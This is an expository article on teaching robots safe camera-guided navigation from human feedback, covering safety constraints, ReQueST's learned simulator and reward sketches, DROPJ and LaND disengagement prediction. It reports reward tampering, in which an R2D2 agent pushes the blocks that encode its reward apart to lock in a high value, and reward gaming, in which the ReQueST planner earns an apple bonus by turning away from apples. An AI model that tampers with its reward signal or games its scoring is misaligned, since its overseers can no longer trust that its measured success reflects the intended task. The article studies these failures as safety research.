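# Learning safe visual navigation from human feedback, and whether it carries over to unseen environments

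## Visual navigation, safety constraints and what counts as an unseen environment

Visual navigation is the task of moving through a space towards a goal, guided mainly by camera images. Delivery robots, household machines and small drones all need to do this. Researchers usually approach it with machine learning, because nobody can write down in advance what every chair leg, kerb or glass door will look like. But a program that learns by trial and error makes many of its worst mistakes early, and on a physical robot those mistakes can break things or hurt people. One response is to have people teach the robot what is dangerous. They can drive the robot, take over its controls, score or compare possible paths, or state a rule. Whether the robot can still avoid danger in a building or street it has never visited is a separate question, and harder to test.

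### How a camera-guided agent works

The agent is the program that chooses the movements. At each step it receives an observation and picks an action, which changes the camera's next view. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) define the agent's policy in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* as the mapping from states to actions. Training adjusts this mapping.

*RVN-Bench* (Lee, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tests indoor robot navigation in simulations built from scans of real homes. The agent has no map and receives only its present and past colour images and the goal's position relative to itself. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn left or right by 30 degrees, or stop. Its body is a cylinder with a radius of 18 centimetres, and any contact with a wall or furniture ends the run.

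A single image does not record how far away objects are. In the simplest camera model, a point X metres to the side, Y metres up and Z metres ahead appears on the image at x = fX/Z and y = fY/Z, where f is the focal length. Doubling X, Y and Z leaves x and y unchanged, so a small box nearby produces the same picture as a box twice the size at twice the distance. *CeRLP* (2026), a paper on navigation across different robot bodies, calls the recovery of absolute distance from one image ill-posed for this reason. Networks that estimate depth typically output relative values, and a robot needs a scale and a shift to convert them to metres.

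This uncertainty leads to collisions. Lee and colleagues trained the same algorithm with three kinds of input and tested it in homes absent from training. The agents collided 8.7 times per kilometre with colour images alone, 3.6 times with depth that another network had estimated from those images, and 1.8 times with the true depth from the simulator. Since some collisions remained even with true depth, errors in judging distance do not explain all of them. A camera cannot see round a corner or down a stairwell behind a ledge, and Gammelli and colleagues note that cameras with built-in depth sensing cannot measure transparent or highly reflective surfaces.

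### Safety as a limit on cost

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by reward. The agent acts, receives a number for how well it did, and shifts towards actions that bring higher numbers. Safety can enter as a second number, the cost, which is positive for unsafe states or actions and zero for the rest. Write R(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect over a run, and C(π) for the total cost it can expect. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the constrained decision problem in its compact form:

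maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here R(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] is the expected sum of the rewards r for each state s and action a over the time steps t. C(π) is the same expression with costs in place of rewards. The discount γ gives later rewards and costs less weight, and d is the limit that a person sets on C(π). Suppose a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the run, and γ is 1. Then C(π) is the probability that a run ends in a collision, and d = 0.02 allows at most 2% of runs to end in one.

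The limit applies to an average, so a policy can satisfy it and still have a few very bad runs. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) lists stricter variants, including a cap on the probability that a run's total cost exceeds a threshold and a cap on the expected cost in the worst fraction of runs.

An older and easier method is to subtract a penalty: maximise R(π) − λC(π), with the weight λ fixed before training. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (Ray and colleagues, 2019) illustrates how this differs from a constraint with a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed, the car may earn more by driving recklessly. Under a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets it. Ray and colleagues point out that no formula gives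 the right fine for a desired safety level before training starts. A fine that is too small produces an unsafe agent, and one that is too large may keep the agent from learning anything. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained a conventional agent in an arena with open edges. A penalty of 1 for falling off worked, but penalties of 5 and 10 kept the training from converging.

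Sometimes no fixed weight works at all. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a small example: minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε. The right answer is x = arcsin ε. With a fixed weight c the problem becomes to minimise cos x + c sin x, and its solution jumps from one end to the other. For c below 1 it is π/2, which ignores the limit, and for c above 1 it is 0, which gives up far more than the limit requires. If x stood for how boldly a robot drives, cos x for the time it loses and sin x for its risk, every fixed penalty except c = 1 would give either a reckless robot or a stationary one, and at c = 1 the two would tie. The usual alternative lets the weight move during training:

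λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d))

In the Lagrangian method, the weight rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls when the policy is below it, at a rate set by η. The weight can oscillate, and Ramirez and colleagues recovered arcsin ε only after they added damping.

Setting a limit does not ensure that the agent meets it. Lee and colleagues compared PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with a small collision penalty in its reward, with a Lagrangian version that had an expected cost limit of 0.0001. In the training homes, PPO collided 15.6 times per kilometre and the Lagrangian version 15.7 times. That is about one collision every 64 metres, far above the limit whether it applies per step or per run. In unseen homes the constrained agent did slightly better, with 13.7 collisions per kilometre against 15.5. The case for constraints is mainly that a stated limit makes such a failure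 visible.

Neither version removes the risk of training itself, because an agent that learns by trial and error finds out about a hazard by running into it. In an example from Rahtz and colleagues, the agent must drive a car off a cliff to learn not to. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that even agents with an explicit safety objective often start with no prior knowledge and have to explore to discover what is safe. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the cost over the whole of training as well as the cost of the finished policy. Human feedback offers a way to avoid this risk, because people already know that cliffs are bad. ReQueST, the system that Rahtz and colleagues tested, confines the agent's encounters with danger to a learned simulation.

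### What each form of feedback reveals about danger

A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines it as a path sampled from an expert's policy, independent of anything the agent has done. Demonstrations give indirect information about danger. If a driver steers round both a flower bed and some harmless gravel, the recording doesn't show which one the driver needed to avoid.

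In a takeover, a person watches the agent drive, seizes the controls when something is going wrong and supplies the right action. The learner gets an example of a dangerous situation and a way out of it, but no record of what would have happened without the takeover. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) separates interventions, which people make while the agent is acting, from corrections, which they make afterwards, and notes that only corrections leave a complete record of the agent's own path. A nervous supervisor who always takes over early may therefore teach the agent to avoid safe situations, and the data will contain no evidence that they were safe.

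A disengagement gives the learner less information. The person switches off the robot's autonomy because of what it was doing or about to do, and the record shows when that happened but not what the robot should have done instead. The learner has to work out a better action from other data.

People can also judge the agent's behaviour instead of driving. They can score a situation or a stretch of movement with a number, which can mark degrees of danger. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018), in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, observe that such evaluation requires little of the person and works even for tasks the person could not perform. It is slow, though, because the agent must happen to behave well before anyone can approve of what it did. A preference label is a judgement that one possible action or path is better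 than another. The better path may still be unsafe, or the worse one acceptable, so rankings alone cannot determine a limit such as d.

Feedback can also be a spoken or written rule, such as "keep off the grass". *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has a category of descriptive feedback, which concerns features of behaviour or outcomes, whereas the other forms mostly concern particular instances. A rule about grass fits that description and applies to every lawn, so rules are attractive for new places. However, the agent must still recognise grass through its camera, and the rule covers only the hazards its author thought of.

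### Why copying drifts

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to reproduce the human's action for each recorded observation. A competent driver stays near the middle of the corridor, so the recordings almost never show the view from ten centimetres off the wall. When a small steering error takes the robot there, the network has few or no examples to go by, so it is more likely to err again and move the robot even further from the demonstrated path.

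*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse a policy trained to copy an expert can perform than the expert. If the policy chooses a wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1, its total cost over T steps can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. The bound grows with T² because the first error can occur at any of T steps and up to T steps can then go wrong. In a hypothetical run of 200 steps with one error per thousand decisions, T²ε is 40, whereas errors that did not compound would add 0.2. This is the worst case, and some problems reach it.

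Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, lets the learner drive, asks the expert for the right action in each state the learner reached, adds those answers to the data and trains again. The excess cost then grows roughly as uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the later cost if the expert takes over afterwards. This helps a great deal when the expert could recover within a few steps, but much less at the edge of a staircase. If a fallen robot counts as failing for the rest of the run, u is close to T and the excess cost again grows roughly as T²ε.

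Goecks and colleagues point out another safety weakness in DAgger: the expert only labels data and doesn't take over when the learner gets into trouble. In their simulated drone landing task, people first gave demonstrations, then intervened while the learner was flying. The drone landed more reliably than with demonstrations alone, and with 32% less data on average.

Both kinds of corrective data add examples of states near the demonstrated path. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) cautions that reacting to deviations does not ensure that the demonstrations cover every unfamiliar situation. Drift takes a policy to unfamiliar positions within a familiar place, so a policy that does not drift in the training building can still fail in a new one.

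### Four ways for a place to be new

An environment is unseen if it is absent from all the training data, but it can differ from the training environments in various ways. A new *layout* puts the same kinds of objects and dangers in other positions. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) tested this change alone in five-by-five grids, each with one square of lava. After training on 1,000 grids, a standard agent still stepped into lava in unseen ones. With enough varied experience, though, a new layout need not be an obstacle. In tests by Lee and colleagues, agents trained in 800 homes reached their first goal only about 1.5% less often in unseen homes from the same collection of scans.

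A new *appearance* changes light, colour, texture or weather, while the geometry may stay the same. Designers often prepare for it by randomising colours during training, as Rahtz and colleagues did with walls and floors. A new *kind of hazard* is harder to handle, because earlier feedback may include nothing like it. If a person has only ever taken over to prevent collisions with furniture, their feedback gives the agent no evidence about stairs. Kenton and colleagues deliberately excluded this case and studied only whether agents avoid the kinds of danger they met in training.

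Safety judgements made for one robot can be wrong for another, even in the same building. A wide robot will hit the sides of a gap that a narrow one passes through safely, and a different lens changes how far away objects appear. *Adapting Monocular Depth Estimation in Novel Scenes through Disparity Refinement* (2026) shows that an object's position in the image stays the same when the focal length and the object's distance are multiplied by the same factor. If the focal length is halved, an obstacle one metre away appears where one at two metres used to, so a policy tuned to the old camera will brake too late.

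Real trials tend to change several of these factors together. Lee and colleagues trained a policy called NoMaD on simulated runs generated by a path planner, with no human teacher. It collided 31.0 times per kilometre in unseen simulated homes and 196.4 times per kilometre, more than six times as often, on a wheeled robot in a real office and house. Layout, appearance and robot all differed, so the 20 physical runs cannot show which of these differences caused the increase.

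### Two questions about transfer

"The safety training carries over" can mean that feedback still reduces violations in a new place, compared with the same agent without feedback, or that the violation rate stays as low as it was in the training places. In an invented example, an agent trained with human feedback collides in 2% of runs in its training places and 10% of runs in new ones, where it would collide in 30% without the feedback. The training carries over in the first sense, because feedback has removed two thirds of the collisions in the new places. It does not carry over in the second, because the collision rate is five times what it was in training. A robot approved under a limit of d = 0.02 would therefore be far over that limit in the new places.

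Knowing how often the agent without feedback collided in the training places would help to explain the gap and choose the right fix. If it collided in 6% of runs, feedback cut collisions by two thirds in both settings, and the new places are just more difficult. If it collided in 30% of runs, as in the new places, feedback was much less effective in the new places than in the training places.

There is some reason to hope that learned safety constraints carry over to unseen environments. Ray and colleagues conjecture that a learned constraint transfers between tasks better than a learned reward, since "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. But their argument concerns new tasks, and in a new place the robot must also recognise the danger on sight. Kenton and colleagues, whose agents learned from simulated mishaps without human teachers, found mixed results.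 In grid worlds, averaging several networks or adding a classifier that blocked dangerous moves significantly reduced the number of catastrophes in unseen grids, though not to the training level. In CoinRun, a platform game with lava pits, averaging made no significant difference. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because a bad jump there leads to disaster only several steps later.

A violation rate needs to be reported with a measure of progress, because an agent can avoid violations by hardly moving. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) reports that a constrained agent had catastrophes in only 2% of runs on simulated racing maps held out from training, against 8% for a rival method. But the constrained agent hardly moved on the new maps, where it earned a reward of about 0.10, compared with about 40 in training. The comparison included only two training runs of this agent.

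## Scoring imagined trajectories: ReQueST in a 3D world

ReQueST teaches an agent what is dangerous without letting it have accidents. People explore a place carefully, and a network learns from their recordings to predict what the camera would show after any series of movements. The network can then simulate a video of the agent walking off a ledge, for example, and a person can mark the moment where things go wrong. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* and tested it on fairly simple tasks, with a computer program standing in for the human judge. Rahtz and colleagues applied it to a three-dimensional arena seen through the agent's own camera, and people supplied all the recordings and judgements.

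### Apples, a cliff edge and two red blocks

The agent must eat three apples by moving close to them. Two lie in the open, and the third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. A run ends when the agent eats the third apple or after 900 steps (about 15 seconds). The colours of the walls and floor, the positions of the two open apples and the agent's starting point change from run to run.

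Rahtz and colleagues built two versions of this arena. In the cliff-edge version, they removed the walls, so the agent can fall off the side, which ends the run. In the dangerous-blocks version, the agent must not touch either of two red blocks. Each version comes in three sizes. The apples are the same distance from the start in all three, but the edges or blocks are further away in the larger arenas, which leaves more room for error.

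The blocks represent a part of the agent's own machinery that it can reach. The idea comes from *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a platform for studying tampering. An agent tampers when it interferes with whatever represents or communicates its objective and then pursues the corrupted version. Most simulations rule this out because the reward reaches the agent through a channel it cannot alter. In REALab, the software encodes the reward as the distance between two blocks, and the agent reads it from that distance.

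In the apple arena, the gap between a base block and an offset block represents the reward. A gap of about one metre means a reward of 0, and the software sends a reward of r by moving the offset block r metres further away. If the agent bumps into the offset block, the reading is wrong only briefly, because the software puts the block back at the next step. Bumping the base block causes a lasting error, because the software keeps placing the offset block relative to the base block's original position. If the agent pushes the base block two metres outwards, every later reward in that run is two too high. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) uses the same kind of blocks to test a different remedy.

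### From careful exploration to a learned simulator

Twenty contractors each spent eight hours steering the agent with a keyboard, 160 hours in all, and produced about 15,000 recordings. Their instructions were to visit every part of the arena, look at things from many angles and avoid the hazard. Eating apples was optional, since the recordings had to cover the whole space and not just the task. A key press is either on or off, so the software randomly varied the size of each movement to cover the whole range the planner could use later.

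Rahtz and colleagues trained a dynamics model on these recordings. An encoder compresses the images seen so far in a run into a list of numbers, called the latent state. A second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. A decoder turns any latent state back into a colour image of 96 by 72 pixels. The model can generate a long video of an imagined trajectory by feeding each predicted state back into the second network and decoding the results.

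Errors in each predicted frame also carry into later ones, so a long prediction can become very inaccurate. To limit this, training compared predictions up to 150 steps ahead with the recorded frames, instead of checking only the next frame. Training one such model took about two weeks on eight graphics processors.

### Drawing the reward by hand

For the first round of feedback, the dynamics model generated 500 clips of random movement, each 50 frames long. A contractor watched each clip and used the mouse to draw a *reward sketch* beneath it, a curve whose height at each frame gives the reward at that moment. The scale on the screen ran from −10 to 10, which corresponds to rewards from −1 to 1. The contractor was to draw 0 with no apple in view, 2.5 for a distant apple and up to 10 for one right in front of the camera. Near an edge or a red block, the curve had to drop straight to −10,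 even if an apple was close by.

The reward model learned to predict the height of the curve from a single image. Each sketch gives a value for every frame, so the 500 sketches yielded about 20,000 values. A preference label would have given only one judgement for each pair of clips. Under the rule for hazards, the contractor marked the approach to the edge as severely as the fall, so the reward model could learn a warning zone without seeing anyone fall.

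In the second round, Rahtz and colleagues had the computer design the clips. Both networks are differentiable, so the computer could calculate how a small change in each action would change the predicted reward. It used this to adjust the actions step by step, making the predicted reward as high as possible in 100 clips and as low as possible in another 100. Clips with high predicted rewards expose cases where the reward model scores bad behaviour highly, which an agent would otherwise find and exploit. Clips with low predicted rewards show what the model classes as dangerous, so the contractor can confirm or correct it. A contractor spent eight hours on the first round and two on the second.

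Reddy and colleagues had found evidence that seeking out danger in this way helps. In Car Racing, a game viewed from above, they removed one type of clip at a time from the method. Leaving out the clips with the lowest predicted reward hurt performance the most, because unsafe states rarely turn up unless someone looks for them.

### Planning, discounting and the apple bonus

The finished agent has no trained policy. It chooses its movements by model predictive control. From its current position it draws 128 random action sequences of 100 steps, each consisting of some turns in one direction followed by straight movement. The dynamics model predicts the 100 images that each sequence would produce, and the reward model scores every image. The planner then computes

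score = r₁ + 0.99 r₂ + 0.99² r₃ + … + 0.99⁹⁹ r₁₀₀

where rₖ is the predicted reward k steps ahead. The agent executes the first 50 actions of the sequence with the highest score and then plans again.

The discount reduces the penalty for distant hazards. At 0.99 per step, a frame at the cliff edge with a reward of −1 lowers the score by 1 at the first step, 0.61 at step 50 and 0.37 at step 100. A small gain early in the plan can therefore outweigh a hazard at its end. The danger is limited for this agent because it plans again after 50 steps and can still turn away. A heavy vehicle with a long braking distance might by then be unable to stop in time. Hazards beyond step 100 don't affect the score at all, and 100 steps last less than two seconds in this arena.

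A second feature distorts the score more. The sketches reward closeness to an apple, so an agent that maximised them would stop beside an apple and never eat it. Rahtz and colleagues therefore programmed a bonus of 100 for when the predicted reward reaches at least 0.7 and then drops to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it does when the agent eats an apple and the apple vanishes.

This bonus is very large compared with the penalties. A plan that spent all of its 100 steps at the cliff edge would lose about 63 points after discounting, which is less than the discounted value of a bonus earned in any of the first 46 steps. The planner therefore trades danger off against apples, rather than keeping it below a limit such as the d in the constrained problem. In the dangerous-blocks arenas, avoiding danger did compete with collecting apples, because the blocks lay on the way to them.

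Planning was also slow. Planning a 900-step run took about 15 minutes with 50 machines working in parallel, roughly sixty times longer than the run lasted.

### Fewer accidents, fewer apples

Rahtz and colleagues compared this agent with R2D2, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learned from the true rewards by trial and error. In the cliff-edge arenas, even in its best case, R2D2 fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer accidents, and contractors caused all of the training accidents by making mistakes while they explored. More careful contractors could have brought the number close to zero.

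R2D2 ate all three apples, though, while the ReQueST agent ate two on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell off the edge in about half of its runs. The ReQueST agent's safety therefore did not come merely from standing still. The 15 evaluations in each arena consisted of five repetitions with each of three reward models, all using the same dynamics model and the same sketches, so they give little indication of how much the outcome would vary with a new set of recordings.

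In one of two further runs that tested parts of the method, the researchers removed every recording in which a contractor had fallen or touched a block. They trained a new dynamics model on the rest, collected new sketches and trained new reward models. The agent's safety at test time did not change significantly. This fits how the contractors drew the sketches, since they gave views from near the edge the full penalty, and those views were still in the data.

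In the other run, people gave simple labels instead of sketches: "good" for eating an apple, "unsafe" near a hazard and "neutral" for everything else. That agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had few "good" examples to learn from. With sketches, people could also give credit for approaching an apple.

In the dangerous-blocks arenas, R2D2 hardly performed the task. It pushed the blocks as far apart as it could, which fixed its reward at a high value for the rest of the run, so eating apples no longer changed it. ReQueST was the only method whose agent could collect apples there, although in the smaller arenas it touched the blocks more often than it had fallen off the cliff.

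This result is only limited evidence that ReQueST solves tampering. The agent gets its reward from the reward model and never reads the blocks, so they are ordinary obstacles to it and moving them would gain it nothing. The human feedback also reached the reward model from outside the arena, where the agent could not interfere with it. Kumar and colleagues argue that such a protected channel will be the exception in practice, because an assistant that works with people can influence how they judge it. Rahtz and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people can recognise an unsafe state when they see it, and that future systems may tamper in ways people cannot recognise.

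Some hazards also lack the warning zone that the sketches rely on. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where the cup can go from safe to broken almost instantly. They suggest practising with plastic cups and hoping that the dynamics model generalises.

### How the agent failed

To trace a failure, Rahtz and colleagues restarted the learned simulator from the moment the agent went wrong and steered through it by hand while watching the predicted rewards. They also looked at the plans the agent had rejected. In one run, the agent turned away from a visible apple. The planner had evaluated a path to the apple, but the reward model had not responded to it.

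Many failures began in the dynamics model. In its predictions, apples appeared and disappeared as the agent moved, and long predictions sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. These faults made the predicted rewards fluctuate, and contractors had trouble judging distances in blurred clips. In separate tests with up to 100,000 recordings of random movement, adding recordings improved the predictions steadily at first, but the gains then levelled off, and even the best model still had these faults. Rahtz and colleagues suspect that the network's design was the limiting factor.

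The agent sometimes earned the apple bonus without eating an apple. It moved close to one and then turned sharply away, which made the predicted reward fall as if the apple had vanished. It could then look back and repeat this. By the same rule, turning from an apple towards the cliff edge would earn the bonus, since −1 is below 0.1, although Rahtz and colleagues report no such case. They attribute the problem to a reward model that processes one image at a time. Eating an apple is a change between two moments, which a single image cannot show.

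In principle, people could use a learned simulator to watch an agent make its mistakes before they release it. Rahtz and colleagues consider this an advantage over offline reinforcement learning, where, without a simulator, the only way to estimate an agent's safety may be to risk a real accident. But to certify an agent, the simulator would have to stay coherent for an entire run and closely match the real arena, and they state that their dynamics models did neither.

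The reward model's error on held-out sketches was a poor guide to the agent's behaviour, so the researchers chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the "real" arena, which was itself a computer simulation. With a physical robot, this would have meant running untested agents in the real world to find out which was best.

### The arenas were never new

None of these tests put the agent in an unseen environment. The colours, apple positions and starting points varied, but they had varied in the same way during the contractors' exploration. Rahtz and colleagues also trained a separate dynamics model for each of the six arenas and tested each in its own arena. The 3- to 20-fold reduction in accidents therefore applies to training an agent for a known place.

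The run without unsafe recordings doesn't change this. It shows that an agent can avoid states nobody visited, such as the fall itself, in an arena people had explored up to the edge, but it doesn't show whether the agent would avoid the edge of another arena. A simple test would have been to move the models trained in the largest arena into the smallest one, and then replace only the dynamics model. This could have shown which of the two networks fails to carry over.

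The dynamics model may cause more trouble than the reward model because it has to predict what will come into view, including things the camera has not yet shown. The reward model scores one image at a time, and a ledge seen from close by looks much the same in a large arena as in a small one.

Rahtz and colleagues ran into this problem in the arenas they had trained on. If the red blocks were not visible in the first frame, the dynamics model "hallucinated" blocks in arbitrary places. They avoided this by starting these runs only from two positions, facing the centre, where the blocks were in view. A robot entering an unfamiliar building could not count on starting with the obstacles in view. It would steer round imaginary obstacles and have no reason to avoid real ones until it had seen them. The encoder uses all earlier images of a run, so looking around first might help.

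### Asking about places the agent has not reached

Reddy and colleagues claimed transfer to new environments. Their clearest evidence comes from a navigation task on a flat square, with the goal towards the lower left corner and a trap towards the upper right. The agent always started at the lower left corner, (0, 0), during training and at the upper right corner, (1, 1), close to the trap, in the test. Agents that asked for feedback only on positions they had visited in training rarely came near the trap and learned nothing about it. They never succeeded in the test, and about 75% of their runs ended in failure. The ReQueST reward model classified every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap.

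The difference came from how the method chose its questions. ReQueST looks for the imagined trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J(τ) measures how useful a person's answer would be. The method uses four versions of it, which favour trajectories that the reward model is unsure about, those with a high predicted reward, those with a low predicted reward, and those unlike the ones already labelled. The second term measures how realistic τ is according to the learned model, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. With λ = 0, the computer may ask about any position, even one the agent could not reach. At the other extreme, which Reddy and colleagues label λ = ∞, every step must follow the dynamics model.

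The navigation task used λ = 0, and each question concerned a single jump from the starting corner to any point in the square, so the computer could ask about the trap directly. Reddy and colleagues describe the set-up as a sanity check, designed so that λ = 0 should do best and λ = ∞ should fail. When the starting point stayed the same, ReQueST did no better than the simpler methods and sometimes did worse.

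This is weak evidence about unseen environments. The test changed only the starting corner and kept the same square, trap and rules of movement. The agent received its coordinates instead of camera images, and the researchers had programmed the dynamics by hand. A digit-recognition test in the same work has a similar weakness. The classifier had to transfer from the digits 5 to 9 to the digits 0 to 4, but the network that generated the questions had trained on all ten digits.

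With images, researchers largely lose the freedom to ask people about any place. In Car Racing, Reddy and colleagues found that viewers couldn't make sense of loosely constrained clips. So they started each clip from a real frame, made it follow the dynamics model, and kept the same starting conditions in training and test. Rahtz and colleagues constrained their clips in the same way. People could therefore comment only on scenes the dynamics model could generate, and it had learned to generate the arena in its recordings.

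### A person drives in the learned simulator

The closest successor to ReQueST is DROPJ, which Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) present in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (a world model is a learned simulator). They mainly criticise ReQueST for the time it takes to design clips. In their Car Racing tests, one optimised 50-step clip took more than three minutes to compute. The version with the best combination of driving and safety needed 75 clips, so the person giving feedback had to wait about four hours in total.

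DROPJ lets a person drive inside the learned simulator instead. All the clips came from ten drives of about 30 seconds each, during which the person sometimes drove onto the grass on purpose. The person then compares pairs of clips and says whether either clip is unsafe. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) had already used a dynamics model to generate pairs for comparison, but without a human driver.

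Kazantzidis and colleagues tested the two changes separately. With the same simple labels as ReQueST, the clips driven by a person somewhat improved the driving, though the evidence was weak (p = 0.06), and made no difference to how often the car left the road. Plain comparisons improved the driving further but had no clear effect on safety. The car left the road significantly less often only when people were also asked about safety. It then drove more cautiously and scored lower than the best version without that question. The safety gain therefore came more from asking people about safety than from the choice of clips.

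Their experiments also come closer to a test of transfer. Every test track was new, although it came from the same generator as the training tracks. The researchers then changed other features of the game, and they describe the effects without giving figures. The car coped with a wider road, with driving the track in reverse, and with a change in the colour of either the grass or the road, but its performance dropped sharply when both colours changed. Kazantzidis and colleagues think that the reward model had learned to reward grey and penalise green, and that it could still guide the car as long as one of those colours remained. If they are right, the feedback meant to teach the car to stay on the road had partly taught it a rule about colours. For small changes, they recommend adding a few more recordings and comparisons from the new conditions.

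The method also depends on accurate answers about danger. When the researchers reversed 10% of the answers about pairs that included an unsafe clip, DROPJ still worked to some extent, but it failed when they reversed more than 15%.

### Learned simulators without a human judge

Most recent work on learned simulators for navigation has concentrated on better predictions and automatic scoring. In *Navigation World Models*, Bar, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a video generator on robot footage and the corresponding movements. To choose a route, the system generates a video for each candidate and compares the last frame with a picture of the goal. They demonstrate this planning in known environments. In unknown ones, the model can generate an imagined journey from a single image, but it has to make up whatever lies outside that image.

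A simulator has to produce clips that people can interpret if humans will judge them, but not if only a planner will use its output. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) concludes that world models help navigation more by predicting hidden parts of the future in a form that a planner can use than by being visually realistic. Wang, Gao and Shen (2026) take this furthest in *Predicting Consequences and Reinforcing Navigation Policies with Latent World Models*, where the model generates no images. It predicts how well the result of a series of movements would match the goal, and they use that prediction as the reward for training a policy entirely inside the model.

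On a real robot, this policy reached the goal in 66.7% of cases across six scenarios, compared with 33.3% for each of two policies trained by imitation. It also reached goals indoors, although its training data came from outdoor areas such as campuses and parks. That is better evidence of transfer to new places than ReQueST has, but only for reaching goals. Wang and colleagues report no collision rate, and no person told the system what to avoid.

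Their training signal also has no penalty for collisions. For a movement the robot did not make, the training label is −log(distance + ε), where the distance runs from the end of the movement to the goal and ε is a small constant. A movement through a wall therefore gets the same label as one around it if both end at the same spot. The policy still learns something about obstacles from the recorded routes, which avoid them.

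Several teams have had to supply their simulators with extra data. For *An Efficient and Multi-Modal Navigation System with One-Step World Model* (2026), researchers recorded 500 trajectories in the indoor environment where the robot would work. A model trained first on a large public dataset and then on these recordings predicted better than one trained on the recordings alone, but it still needed data from the robot's new environment. *ReSim* (2025) addresses the shortage of dangerous examples in simulators for self-driving cars. Nobody can collect a wide range of hazardous manoeuvres on real roads, so it adds other kinds of data to its training and transfers a reward learned in conventional simulation to real scenes. The apple arena required no recordings of falls because the edge was visible from a safe distance, but dangerous traffic situations are more varied, and ordinary driving may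 include no relevant near-misses.

*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) describes a driving policy that was trained in a simulator learned from human driving data and has been used for driver assistance on real roads. The paper covers only steering and leaves speed control for future work. *RIWANav* (2026) applies a similar approach to navigation in cities. Its policy first copies expert routes, which provide the human input, and then proposes several short routes from a recorded scene. A learned simulator predicts what each route would look like, and a formula scores the outcomes instead of a person with a mouse. Training shifts the policy towards routes that score above average, with a penalty for straying too far from the original policy and the expert routes.

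The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes one system that plans in imagination under an explicit cost limit, enforced by the Lagrangian method, and another that uses a vision-language model to assess risk. It also reports that Google's Gemini Robotics team has evaluated robot policies inside a video generator, and it concludes that one learned model can be used both to train a policy and to test it. This saves effort, but training and testing then share the model's errors. If the model leaves out a glass door, the policy will learn to drive through the doorway, and a test in the same model will record no collision.

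## Predicting when a person would switch the robot off: LaND on sidewalks

ReQueST needs people to explore a place for hours and then score clips of imagined trajectories. Delivery robot tests already produce a cruder kind of human judgement without extra work, because a safety monitor follows the robot and switches off its autonomy when it goes wrong. Developers usually count these disengagements to measure progress and study them to find faults. *LaND*, short for "learning to navigate from disengagements" (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020), uses them as labels to train a network that predicts which movements would make the monitor switch off the robot's autonomy. The robot then chooses movements with a low predicted chance of disengagement.

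### From the off switch to a label

The robot was a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled machine with one wide-angle camera. A person followed it with a remote control and switched off its autonomy if it hit an obstacle, drove into the street or turned into a driveway, or was about to do one of these. The person then steered it back onto the sidewalk and switched the autonomy back on. Every half metre, the software saved the camera image, the steering command and whether autonomy was on.

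The network takes the current image and a planned sequence of H steering commands. Its first part condenses the image into a list of numbers. Its second part starts from those numbers, processes the commands one at a time, and after each one outputs the chance that autonomy will be off at that step. Unlike the dynamics model in ReQueST, the network does not predict future camera images, so it cannot produce the blurred frames and imaginary blocks that caused trouble in the apple arena.

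Let y be 1 if autonomy was off at a given step and 0 if it was on, and let p be the predicted chance that it was off. Training minimises the cross-entropy, summed over the steps:

loss = −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Confident mistakes add a lot to the loss. If the monitor did switch the robot off, a prediction of 0.9 adds about 0.11, while a prediction of 0.1 adds about 2.30.

One of two changes Kahn and colleagues made to the usual training procedure was to fill half of each batch with sequences that end in a disengagement. Disengagements are rare in the data, so the batches would otherwise contain few of them. This rebalancing should make the predicted probabilities higher than the real frequencies. The predictions can still rank paths, but an output of 0.02 does not mean a 2% risk, so it can't be checked against a limit such as the d in the constrained problem.

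The other change was to extend sequences in which the disengagement comes before step H. Kahn and colleagues filled the remaining steps with random steering commands and more "off" labels, assuming that no steering could undo the failure. The output at step k is therefore roughly the chance that the monitor has switched the robot off by step k.

### Comparing two paths

The robot plans by model predictive control, as in ReQueST, and looks for the series of commands with the lowest cost:

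cost = Σ pₖ + α Σ ‖aₖ − g‖²

Here pₖ is the predicted chance of a disengagement at step k, aₖ is the steering command, g is the heading the robot should take at a junction, and α sets how much that heading matters. The experiments included no junctions, so Kahn and colleagues set α to 0. The robot's only task was to keep driving without a disengagement.

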